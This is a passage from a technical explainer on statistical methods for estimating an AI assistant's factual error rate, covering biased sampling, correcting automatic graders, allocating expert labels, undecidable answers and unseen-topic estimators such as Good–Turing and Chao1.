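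The model assumes that the strata scatter around the regression in the same way and that the sampling errors are roughly normal with known variances. Both assumptions matter most for small strata. If the assistant answered all five questions in a stratum correctly, the usual formula would give a sampling variance of zero, and the model would treat that stratum's 0% error rate as exact.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) applied this approach to language models in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They first used 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task. They knew phi-4's result on every question but gave each method only a random tenth of the results, about 27 per task type. They repeated this 100 times.

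The simplest method used the sample alone. Another adjusted each estimate with information available for every question, such as the share of earlier models that answered it correctly:

adjusted estimate = sample estimate + λ × (average for all questions − average for sampled questions)

Both averages are of the extra information. If the sampled questions were easier than the rest, for example, the adjustment lowers the estimated accuracy. The researchers chose λ from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives basic prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic grades with trusted ones. They then smoothed the adjusted estimates with a Fay–Herriot model. In a further version, they let the estimates for task types from the same benchmark influence one another more.

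| Method | Typical error with a small model's answers as extra information | Typical error with past difficulty as extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Sample alone | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Adjusted | 8.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Adjusted and smoothed | 7.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Adjusted and smoothed, with benchmark groups | 7.0 points | 5.9 points |

The lowest typical error, 5.9 points, is close to the 5.6 points that the simplest method achieved with twice as many questions. Most of the gain came from the extra information. Smoothing the sample estimates towards a common average without that information reduced the typical error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points.

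Their second data set was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers treated these conversations as the traffic of one deployed service and estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than factual accuracy, but the sampling problem is the same.

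With a random tenth of the ratings, estimates from the sample alone were typically off by 2.5 points. The best smoothed estimates, which used an automatic judge's scores and facts about each response, such as its length, were typically off by 1.5 points. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise sample estimates, smoothing cut the width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7. Across all combinations, the intervals still contained the true value about 94% of the time.

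Grouping related categories gave the best results on the leaderboard, but not on PRISM once the models included facts about each response. The researchers therefore devised a procedure that chooses a method by repeatedly setting aside part of the sample. On average, the error this procedure reported for the chosen method was 1.07 times the actual error, compared with four times for an uncorrected version. The researchers do not settle when such a model can be trusted for a category with no graded examples, such as the invented assistant's undocumented stratum.

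### What a large biased sample is worth

All of those results depend on random sampling. For a sample that is not random, Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error. Let n be the number of tested items, N the number in the population and f = n/N. Let R be 1 for an item in the test and 0 for any other, and let y be 1 if the model gets the item wrong and 0 if it does not. Then

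test error rate − true error rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and y over the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of y. The derivation is short. The covariance of R and y equals f times the difference between the test's error rate and the true one. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the identity.

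A random sample has a correlation close to zero, and the larger the population, the closer to zero it typically is. Other samples have no such guarantee. To see what a small correlation does, we can ask how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

effective sample size ≈ f/((1 − f)ρ²)

Suppose a test contains 100,000 of a million items and the correlation is 0.01. The effective sample size is 0.1/(0.9 × 0.0001), or about 1,100. If the true error rate is 10.8%, the error rate on the test is 11.7%. This gap comes from a slight difference in selection, with items the model gets wrong having a 10.9% chance of entering the test, compared with 9.9% for the others.

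Treating the 100,000 items as a random sample would give a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 11.9%, which misses the true rate. Adding items while keeping f and ρ the same would narrow the interval around the same wrong value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He estimated the correlation for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. At that correlation, a poll of 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

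Kawano, Li and Parker used PRISM to show the same effect in AI evaluation. PRISM's participants chose one response to continue each conversation, and they rated chosen responses at 81.7 on average and rejected ones at 54.1. Kawano, Li and Parker drew samples in which rejected responses were almost twice as likely to be included as chosen ones, much as a company might mostly review conversations that drew complaints. When they sampled 5% of the ratings, the correlation between inclusion and satisfaction had a magnitude of 0.029. By Meng's formula, these roughly 3,400 ratings estimate overall satisfaction about as accurately as 63 random ones would.

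The bias persisted as the samples grew, and far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value. Prediction-powered inference did not help, because the automatic judge's mistakes in the biased sample were not typical of its mistakes elsewhere. Post-stratification would have worked in this case if the tester had known which responses participants had chosen, because selection depended only on those choices. But testers rarely know everything that influenced selection in real traffic.

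A tester cannot calculate ρ from the test alone, because that requires the error rate on untested items. The identity also does not show where an error comes from. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to criticism of large vaccination surveys, objects that the identity leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling. In a factuality test, for example, a grader might mark correct answers as wrong. The paper also argues that a biased survey can still be useful for following trends. Similarly, a biased test might still show that one model is better than another if the bias affects both about equally.

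A tester can detect the bias by also grading a small random sample. In the Californian simulations, the most accurate method combined the biased sample with a random one that recorded the same outcome, and compared the two to estimate how strongly selection depended on that outcome. With the most extreme selection, its typical error was 4.0 points, compared with 5.7 for a similar model that used only the random sample and 16.8 for the combined method when its selection model left out the outcome. The best method's intervals were still too narrow, and contained the true value 77% of the time. A tester with 100,000 convenient questions could do something similar by grading replies to about a thousand random queries.

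## How can answers be graded when sources are thin?

Sampling and weighting help only if the tester can tell which replies are wrong. Most testers have another language model, called a grader or judge, check each reply against a reference answer or web pages it finds. For rarely documented facts, where the assistant makes most of its errors, there may be no reference answer or web page to check against.

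### Missing, ambiguous and conflicting evidence

Grading is fairly easy with a good reference answer, though the grader may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told model judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges were less likely to follow the reference when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, so they may follow references on obscure subjects quite well.

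The greater difficulty is getting a reference at all. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that a judge without a reference may know nothing about rare entities, so it lets the judge search the web or decline to grade. But a search may find nothing that settles the matter. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and compared the articles' claims with Wikipedia. On subjects that have a Wikipedia page, the page supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Even if every verdict was right, the error rate on these subjects could be anywhere from 1.2% to almost 32%.

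Contradictions are rare partly because reference works seldom rule things out. A biography usually names the university someone attended but doesn't list the ones they didn't. About 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia page. For those with usable evidence on 133 selected websites, the sites supported 57.6% of claims.

Human checkers have the same problem. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators read search results for 320 claims and found support for only 55%. Unsupported claims are also hard to remove in advance. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues tried to predict from a medical claim's wording whether a search would find evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.82 at recognising claims with evidence but 0.27 at recognising those without.

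Automatic checkers may also disagree about the same evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two checkers to compare 2,000 claims by Reddit's AI search tool with the comments the tool had retrieved. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%. In total, 8.7% of the claims were rejected by both checkers and 31.1% by at least one. The true rate could still be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, since both checkers can make the same mistake.

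Shared names cause further errors, because a grader may compare a correct answer about one village with a page about another village of the same name. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) found that 8% to 30% of the long-tail questions in three popular datasets, PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA, name entities that share their names with others. Clarifying which entity each question referred to raised models' accuracy by up to 24.7%, so some of their apparent ignorance of rare facts came from ambiguous questions.

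Sources can also conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test built from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected. One language model looked for pages that disagreed about the same fact, and another turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 questions. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions without independent, authoritative support for both answers, which left 1,094.

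Only 258 of these questions involve a plain disagreement between reports. In 459, the sources use different scopes or definitions, and the rest reflect changes over time or different ways of measuring. Some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, the day of her baptism. In other cases, one account is wrong. For example, an early report gave 78 votes for a New Zealand marriage bill that had received 80.

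The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, only one for 45.3%, and a failed answer for 2.4%. If the test had accepted just one account per question, chosen at random, about half of those single-account answers would have counted as wrong, and the error rate would have been 25%. ElephantBench does not show how often sources conflict in general, because Pan and colleagues searched for conflicts. Their automatic judge, which had both reference answers, agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of replies.

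Some fact-checking systems, such as *OpenFC* (2026), have separate verdicts for "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". A grader who can only choose "right" or "wrong" has to guess in these cases.

### Correcting a biased grader

The invented assistant gets 108 of every 1,000 replies wrong. Suppose an automatic grader catches 90% of these but also marks 5% of the other 892 as wrong.

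0.90 × 108 + 0.05 × 892 = 97.2 + 44.6 = 141.8

The grader's estimate of the overall error rate is 14.2%, but the true rate is 10.8%. The estimate is too high because most replies are correct, so the grader wrongly flags more correct replies than it misses errors. For undocumented queries, where 60% of replies are wrong, missed errors are more common than false alarms and the estimate falls to 56%. For densely documented queries, the estimate is 7.6%, more than double the true 3%. The grader therefore understates how steeply errors rise with rarity.

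To derive a correction, let p be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly fails. The reported rate a is

a = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (0.1418 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.108, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f.

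The tester estimates s and f from replies that experts have also graded. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's results on 65,704 pairs, and explicitly assumed that both rates were the same throughout.

That assumption is doubtful for rare facts. Suppose the tester measures s and f only on well-documented questions, where experts can easily check answers, and gets 90% and 5%. On questions with little or no documentation, the grader might miss more errors because it accepts plausible falsehoods, or raise more false alarms because it rejects answers it cannot confirm.

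| Grader's performance on poorly documented questions | Reported error rate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, fails 5% of other replies | 14.2% | 10.8% |
| Catches 50% of errors, fails 5% of other replies | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| Catches 90% of errors, fails 40% of other replies | 17.2% | 14.3% |

In the second row, the correction turns an estimate that was nearly right by luck into one that is 3 points too low.

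The correction is also unreliable when the grader is poor, because it divides by s − f. If s is 50% and f is 30%, any mistake in the reported rate becomes five times as large. In a case study of multiple-choice biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge's s − f was 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5. Using the same correction for both models in this case could rank the less accurate one first, with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking s − f separately for each model, and a tester could do the same for each stratum.

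### Combining cheap grades with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference does not assume that s and f are constant. An automatic grader marks all N replies, and experts mark a random sample of n of them. Let gᵢ be 1 if the grader marks reply i as wrong and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the expert's verdict, coded the same way.

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

The first sum covers all replies, and the second covers the experts' sample. On average, the first term equals the error rate the grader reports, E(g), and the second equals E(y) − E(g). Adding them therefore gives the true error rate, E(y), on average, however inaccurate the grader is.

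Suppose the grader marks 14.2% of 100,000 replies as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000, the experts find 115 errors and the grader reports 150.

14.2% + (11.5% − 15.0%) = 10.7%

The experts' sample alone would give an estimated error rate of 11.5%. But the grader marked a larger share of answers wrong in that sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many wrong answers. The formula adjusts for this.

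Survey statisticians have used the same formula, called the difference estimator, since the 1970s. For example, a statistical agency might have a predicted income for everyone on a register and the true income for a sample. It would average all the predictions and add the sample's average prediction error (true minus predicted income). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), also states this.

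The two methods differ only in what they treat as random. Survey sampling treats the N units as the whole population, while prediction-powered inference usually treats them as a sample from an unlimited stream. With 100,000 replies, the second treatment adds almost nothing to the uncertainty.

A later version, PPI++, takes the difference between the grader's rate on all replies and its rate on the experts' sample, and multiplies it by a factor λ, as in the adjustment that Kawano, Li and Parker used. The best λ is the covariance of the experts' and the grader's verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts. It is close to 1 for an excellent grader and 0 for a useless one. For the grader that catches 90% of errors and fails 5% of other replies in every stratum, the best λ is 0.67. Mozer shows that PPI++ matches another survey method, the generalised regression estimator.

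| Method, with 1,000 random expert labels | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.98 points | 1,000 |
| Correction using s and f | 0.85 points | 1,340 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.74 points | 1,780 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.67 | 0.64 points | 2,340 |

All of this depends on choosing the replies to label at random, as the PRISM example showed, so the experts must not skip questions they find hard to check. If some replies are more likely to be chosen than others, and those chances are known, the tester can weight the labelled replies, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does. Lee and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled replies have a different true error rate from the rest, for example because they come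 from an older test. The correction with s and f can still work then if the grader behaves the same way on both sets.

A single correction for all strata can also mislead. In the example of the grader that catches only half of the errors on poorly documented questions, prediction-powered inference and the correction with s and f both give the right overall error rate on average if the labels cover a random sample of all queries. But if the tester applies the same overall corrections to the undocumented stratum, they give error rates of 31% and 44%, respectively, when the true rate is 60%. Mozer derives this kind of bias for experiments that compare two groups, and shows that more labels do not reduce it. Correcting each group separately with its own expert labels fixes the problem.

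### Dividing expert labels among strata

An automatic grader changes the Neyman allocation, because the experts only need to supply what the grader cannot predict. If the grader's verdicts explain a share Rₕ² of the variance in stratum h, then the best allocation makes nₕ proportional to

wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)(1 − Rₕ²))

The next table uses the grader that misses half of the errors on poorly documented questions, with the best λ for each stratum.

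| Stratum | Variance explained by the grader | Expert labels without a grader | Expert labels with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 30% | 410 | 433 |
| Moderately documented | 56% | 301 | 253 |
| Sparsely documented | 28% | 191 | 205 |
| Undocumented online | 22% | 98 | 109 |

With the grader, the standard error falls from 0.79 to 0.62 points. Matching that without the grader would take about 1,600 labels. The moderately documented stratum needs fewer labels because the grader is most informative there. With λ fixed at 1, the standard error would be at least 0.82 points, worse than ignoring the grader, because the grader's false alarms in the densely documented stratum outnumber the real errors and add more noise than the grader removes.

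Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, found that grouping items well and dividing human ratings well among the groups can make confidence intervals substantially narrower. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings a tester needs. In one example, an LLM judge rates 500 items in each of two groups, and its ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the tester needs 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. If the tester divides them poorly, the same precision takes 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, more than twice as many in total.

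Most of that saving comes from having the judge at all. In Kim's comparisons, dividing labels unequally saved up to 12.9% over using the same sampling rate in both groups, but barely 2% when the judge's quality differed less between them. The calculation requires an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot used only well-documented questions, it would probably overestimate the judge's quality on rarely documented ones, and the tester would collect too few labels.

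### Sources of truth outside the web

Expert labels are useful only if the experts can find out the truth. For a private or local matter, the best judge may be the person concerned. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his own biography and marked the errors himself. Thirteen models made no errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four, including a false claim that he had held a postdoctoral position at McGill University, and Grok 4 made nine, including crediting him with awards he had not won.

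These counts are not error rates, because the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest and so had more room for mistakes. A researcher with publications is also much better documented than most people, although Monperrus considers himself representative of people who are not celebrities. He has no known namesakes, which removes one of the main difficulties of grading rare facts.

He then gave automatic judges a list of the false statements he had found and had them look for these in the biographies. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, found 87.5% of them, and 98.7% of the statements it flagged were real errors. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and only a quarter of its flags were correct. Even the best judge could not recognise an error that was missing from his list.

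Other questions call for other sources.

| Source of truth | What it can settle | Main costs | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or firm concerned | Careers, family details, a firm's services | Finding them and getting their consent | The dead, those who decline, and facts they misremember or prefer to hide |
| Local or specialist experts | Village history, dialects, trade practices | Recruitment, pay and second opinions | Places and trades where the tester has no contacts |
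| Archives | Past births, property sales, court cases | Travel, reading time and copying fees | People whose records nobody kept, and most recent events |
| Private records | Repair histories, internal rules, membership lists | Permission, privacy safeguards and staff time | Organisations that refuse access, and anything they did not record |

The person a question is about may answer it in a minute, while an archivist may need a day. Private records can be precise, but other researchers usually cannot inspect them to check the grades. Any of these sources can be wrong. Two villagers may date the same flood to different years, and a clerk may have miscopied a birth date. Kim's calculations treat human ratings as correct, so they do not account for disagreement or mistakes among the experts.

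The choice of source can also bias the sample. People with public email addresses are easier to reach, and the model's answers about them are probably more accurate too. A tester should therefore draw the queries first and then look for people who know the answers, because writing questions to suit willing experts would produce another convenience sample.

### Bounds for undecidable answers

Some statements will remain undecidable. FactBench counts each of these as half an error, but the share that is false may not be half. Survey statisticians would treat the verdicts on these statements as missing data, like the answers of people who did not respond.

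Suppose a tester grades replies to 1,000 random queries to the invented assistant, without any mistakes, but cannot decide 50 of them.

| Stratum | Replies | Found wrong | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 600 | 18 | 0 |
| Moderately documented | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Sparsely documented | 100 | 20 | 24 |
| Undocumented online | 50 | 5 | 26 |
| All queries | 1,000 | 68 | 50 |

If none of the undecidable replies is wrong, the error rate in this sample is 68/1,000, or 6.8%. If all of them are wrong, it is 118/1,000, or 11.8%. As with an empty stratum, a larger sample would not close this 5-point gap.

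Common shortcuts give a single error rate by making an assumption about the undecidable replies. Dropping them gives 68/950, or 7.2%. Assuming they are wrong as often as the other replies in their stratum gives 8.0%. Both figures are too low here, because 40 of the 50 undecidable replies are wrong and the true rate is 10.8%. It is plausible that most undecidable replies would be wrong, because sources are more likely to confirm a true statement than to refute a false one. Abstentions lower the second figure further. They need no checking, so they all count as decided replies and reduce the error rate that is applied to the undecidable ones.

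A follow-up can narrow the range. The tester could pick 20 of the 50 undecidable replies at random and pay for archive visits or telephone calls to settle them. If 16 turn out to be wrong, the estimate for all 50 is 80%, and the overall error rate is

6.8% + 5% × 80% = 10.8%

Following up only 20 of the 50 adds a standard error of about 0.35 points. If five of the 20 are still undecidable, the range shrinks from 5 points to 1.25.

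## How can a sample show how much it has missed?

Even if experts grade every reply correctly, a sample of 1,000 queries contains only some of the topics that an assistant's users ask about. Biologists have the same problem when they trap animals, because they never catch many of the rare species. They estimate how much they have missed from the number of species they caught only once or twice, and the same arithmetic works for topics in a query log.

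### Butterflies and Shakespeare's words

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. In *The relation between the number of species and the number of individuals*, Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943) analysed his collection of 9,031 butterflies from 620 species. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. A formula that needs only his counts of the species he had already caught gives an estimate of 75.

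Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. He used 14,376 of those only once and 4,343 twice. They estimated that an equal volume of newly discovered Shakespeare would contain about 11,430 distinct words that are not in the known works, with a standard error of 178. They also estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his works, but could give no upper limit.

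A random sample of queries gives a tester a good estimate of the chance that the next query will be about a new topic, and a fairly good estimate of how many new topics a second sample of the same size would add. It gives only a lower bound on the total number of topics.

### The chance that the next topic is new

Suppose a tester randomly samples 1,000 queries sent to the invented assistant and finds that they cover 700 topics. Of these topics, 600 appear once (singletons) and 60 appear twice (doubletons). The other 40 account for the remaining 280 queries.

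The simplest estimate of how often users ask about a topic is its share of the sample. But Gale and Sampson point out in *Good-Turing frequency estimation without tears* (1995) that this method gives every unseen item a probability of zero, although a population with many rare items probably has quite a few that the sample missed. The missing mass is the combined probability of all those items. If f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of queries, the Good–Turing estimator is

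missing mass ≈ f₁/n = 600/1,000 = 60%

About 60% of future queries should therefore concern topics outside the tester's 700. The same calculation gives a 1.3% chance that Corbet's next butterfly would belong to a new species.

According to Imaginary's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, the formula is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who found it while breaking codes in the Second World War. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), Good credited Turing with first suggesting it.

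Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive the estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. Suppose we set aside one query and check whether its topic appears among the other 999. If it does not, the topic would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. Repeating this for all 1,000 queries gives one new topic per singleton, or 600 in 1,000.

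To see how accurate this is, let pᵢ be the chance that a query concerns topic i. The query set aside concerns topic i with probability pᵢ, and the other n − 1 queries all miss that topic with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. On average, therefore,

f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

missing mass after n queries = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent. The estimator is slightly too high on average, but Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a proof that this bias is never more than 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here. They also give a formula for the typical error in a large sample, where f₂ is the number of doubletons:

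√((2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n))/n) = √((0.12 + 0.24)/1,000) = 1.9 percentage points

For 1,000 queries, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how the topics' probabilities are distributed. The tester does not need to know how many topics there are.

Good's paper also corrects the estimates for topics that do appear. A topic that appears r times should count as if it had appeared (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/fᵣ times, where fᵣ is the number of topics that appear r times. With 600 singletons and 60 topics that appear twice, each singleton counts as 2 × 60/600 = 0.2 appearances. The average singleton topic therefore has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the subject of a query, although it makes up 1 in 1,000 of the sample. Most singletons happened to come up from a much larger pool of equally obscure topics that did not.

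### A lower bound on the number of topics

The unseen topics receive 60% of queries, which gives a rough idea of how large the pool is. If each were as likely to be queried as the average singleton topic, at 1 in 5,000, there would be 0.60 × 5,000 = 3,000 of them. But topics missing from the sample are probably rarer than those in it, so there are probably more than 3,000.

The statistician Anne Chao made this argument exact in 1984. The expected numbers of topics that appear zero, one and two times are

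E(f₀) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

E(f₁) = n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

E(f₂) = (n(n − 1)/2) Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ bᵢ²) for any numbers aᵢ and bᵢ. Let aᵢ² be the term in the first sum, (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and bᵢ² the term in the third, pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻². Then aᵢbᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the term in the second, and the inequality becomes

(E(f₁)/n)² ≤ E(f₀) × 2E(f₂)/(n(n − 1))

Rearranging gives a lower bound on the number of unseen topics:

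E(f₀) ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E(f₁)²/(2E(f₂))

The Chao1 estimator replaces the expected values with the observed counts and adds the number of topics in the sample. The factor (n − 1)/n is so close to 1 that it hardly changes the estimate here.

Chao1 = 700 + 600²/(2 × 60) = 700 + 3,000 = 3,700 topics

If the sample has no doubletons, the formula divides by zero, so statisticians instead estimate the unseen part as f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain that the name Chao1 comes from a 1994 paper by Colwell and Jonathan Coddington.

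The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every topic has the same probability. The more the probabilities vary, the further the true number can lie above the bound. Suppose 30,000 topics each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the subject of a query. About 297 of them would appear once in a sample of 1,000, and only one or two would appear twice. Another 1,150 topics, each with a 1 in 2,600 chance, would supply almost all the other singletons and doubletons. The tester would find about the same counts as before, and the missing mass would still be about 60%, but there would be more than 31,000 topics, over eight times the Chao1 figure.

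Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, measured Chao1's shortfall in simulations with 1,000 species and samples of 1,000 animals. When all species were equally common, Chao1's estimates averaged 1,006. In six simulations with unequal species, they averaged between 755 and 858, and the 95% intervals contained the true number in at most 31% of samples. The intervals account for chance variation in the counts, but not for the gap between Chao1's lower bound and the true number of species.

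Chiu's own estimator also uses the number of species that appear three times. Its estimates averaged 862 to 954 in the same six simulations, which is closer but still too low. The numbers of words Shakespeare used exactly once and exactly twice alone give a lower bound of about 23,800 for the words he knew but did not use. Efron and Thisted got their higher figure of 35,000 by also counting words he used more often.

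### Predicting a larger sample

Before paying for more labels, a tester may want to know how many new topics they would bring. Good and Toulmin (1956), in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, found a way to estimate this. Let the second sample be t times as large as the first, and let λᵢ = npᵢ be the average number of times that topic i appears in a sample of n. If appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the first sample misses topic i and the second one catches it with probability

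e^(−λᵢ) × (1 − e^(−tλᵢ))

The expression in brackets equals the infinite series tλᵢ − (tλᵢ)²/2! + (tλᵢ)³/3! − … The expected number of topics that appear exactly k times in the first sample is Σ e^(−λᵢ)λᵢᵏ/k!. Each term of the series therefore matches one of the counts the tester already has, and adding them over all topics gives

new topics ≈ tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − t⁴f₄ + …

Corbet planned to repeat his two years of trapping, so t is 1 and the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 species. For another 1,000 queries to the invented assistant, the first two terms give 600 − 60 = 540 new topics. Each of the 40 more common topics then adds 1 if it appeared an odd number of times and subtracts 1 if it appeared an even number, so the estimate must be between 500 and 580.

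The formula fails when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t then grow with every term. For a second sample of 2,000 queries, t is 2 and a topic that appeared seven times adds 2⁷ = 128 to the estimate. If all 40 common topics appeared seven times, the estimate would be

2 × 600 − 4 × 60 + 128 × 40 = 6,080 new topics

An estimate of 6,080 topics is impossible, since 2,000 queries cannot bring that many. If 20 of the common topics had appeared six times and the other 20 eight times, the estimate would have been −5,440. The common topics provide almost no information about rare ones, but they dominate the result. The formula is still correct on average, but its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that Good and Toulmin call it useless without modification once the enlarged sample is more than twice the original.

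The usual remedy is to give less weight to topics that appear often. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random term and average over the possible cut-offs. Cutting it at a fixed term causes a large bias, but the bias typically changes sign from one term to the next, so averaging cancels most of it. With their recommended settings, the estimate for 2,000 more queries is about 960 new topics, whether the common topics appeared six, seven or eight times.

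Orlitsky and colleagues also prove that the range of reliable prediction, measured as a multiple of the first sample, grows only with the logarithm of that sample's size, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every distribution. Increasing the first sample from 1,000 queries to a million would only double that multiple.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows that Good and Toulmin's original formula is close to the best possible for predictions up to a doubling of the sample. For larger samples, he proposes new weights. He tested them in simulations where the further sample was five times as large as the first. His 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for seven of eight distributions, but only 78% of the time for the eighth, in which 5,000 items were equally likely.

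Efron and Thisted show how quickly uncertainty grows without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. They calculated the smallest and largest numbers of new words consistent with Shakespeare's counts, allowing for about one standard error in each count.

| Length of newly discovered works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known works | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 5 times as long | 29,898 | 45,865 |
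| 10 times as long | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The sample sets no upper limit on the size of Shakespeare's vocabulary. He might have known a million words so rare that, on average, only one of them would appear in all his known works, and such words would hardly change the counts. To estimate a total rather than a lower bound, a statistician has to assume something more, such as a minimum probability for every item.

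### Matching topics and other assumptions

All these estimates depend on deciding when two items are the same. Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" as different words, and counting them as one would have changed every figure. Topics are harder to match than words. A user who asks when the number 12 bus leaves and another who asks for "the village timetable" may want the same information, while two questions about Newton may concern different villages with that name.

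Suppose 100 of the tester's 600 singletons are paraphrases of questions about the common topics. Merging them with those topics leaves 600 topics and 500 singletons. The estimated missing mass falls to 50%, and Chao1 falls to 600 + 500²/120, or about 2,700. Other mistakes can have larger effects.

| What the tester discovers about the original counts | Topics | Singletons | Doubletons | Missing mass | Chao1 |
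|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 700 | 600 | 60 | 60% | 3,700 |
| 100 singletons are paraphrases of common topics | 600 | 500 | 60 | 50% | 2,700 |
| 100 singletons are 50 pairs of paraphrases | 650 | 500 | 110 | 50% | 1,800 |
| 30 doubletons each combine two places with the same name | 730 | 660 | 30 | 66% | 8,000 |

The missing mass varies by 16 points across these cases, while the largest Chao1 figure is more than four times the smallest. Chao1 is more sensitive because it squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of doubletons, which is often small. A tester should therefore check the singletons and doubletons by hand before relying on Chao1.

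The estimates also assume independent draws. A user who gets a poor answer may ask again, which turns a singleton into a doubleton although only one person was interested in the topic. If this explains 30 of the 60 doubletons, the sample contains 970 independent requests, with 630 singletons and 30 doubletons. The estimated missing mass is then 65%, and the Chao1 estimate is about 7,300.

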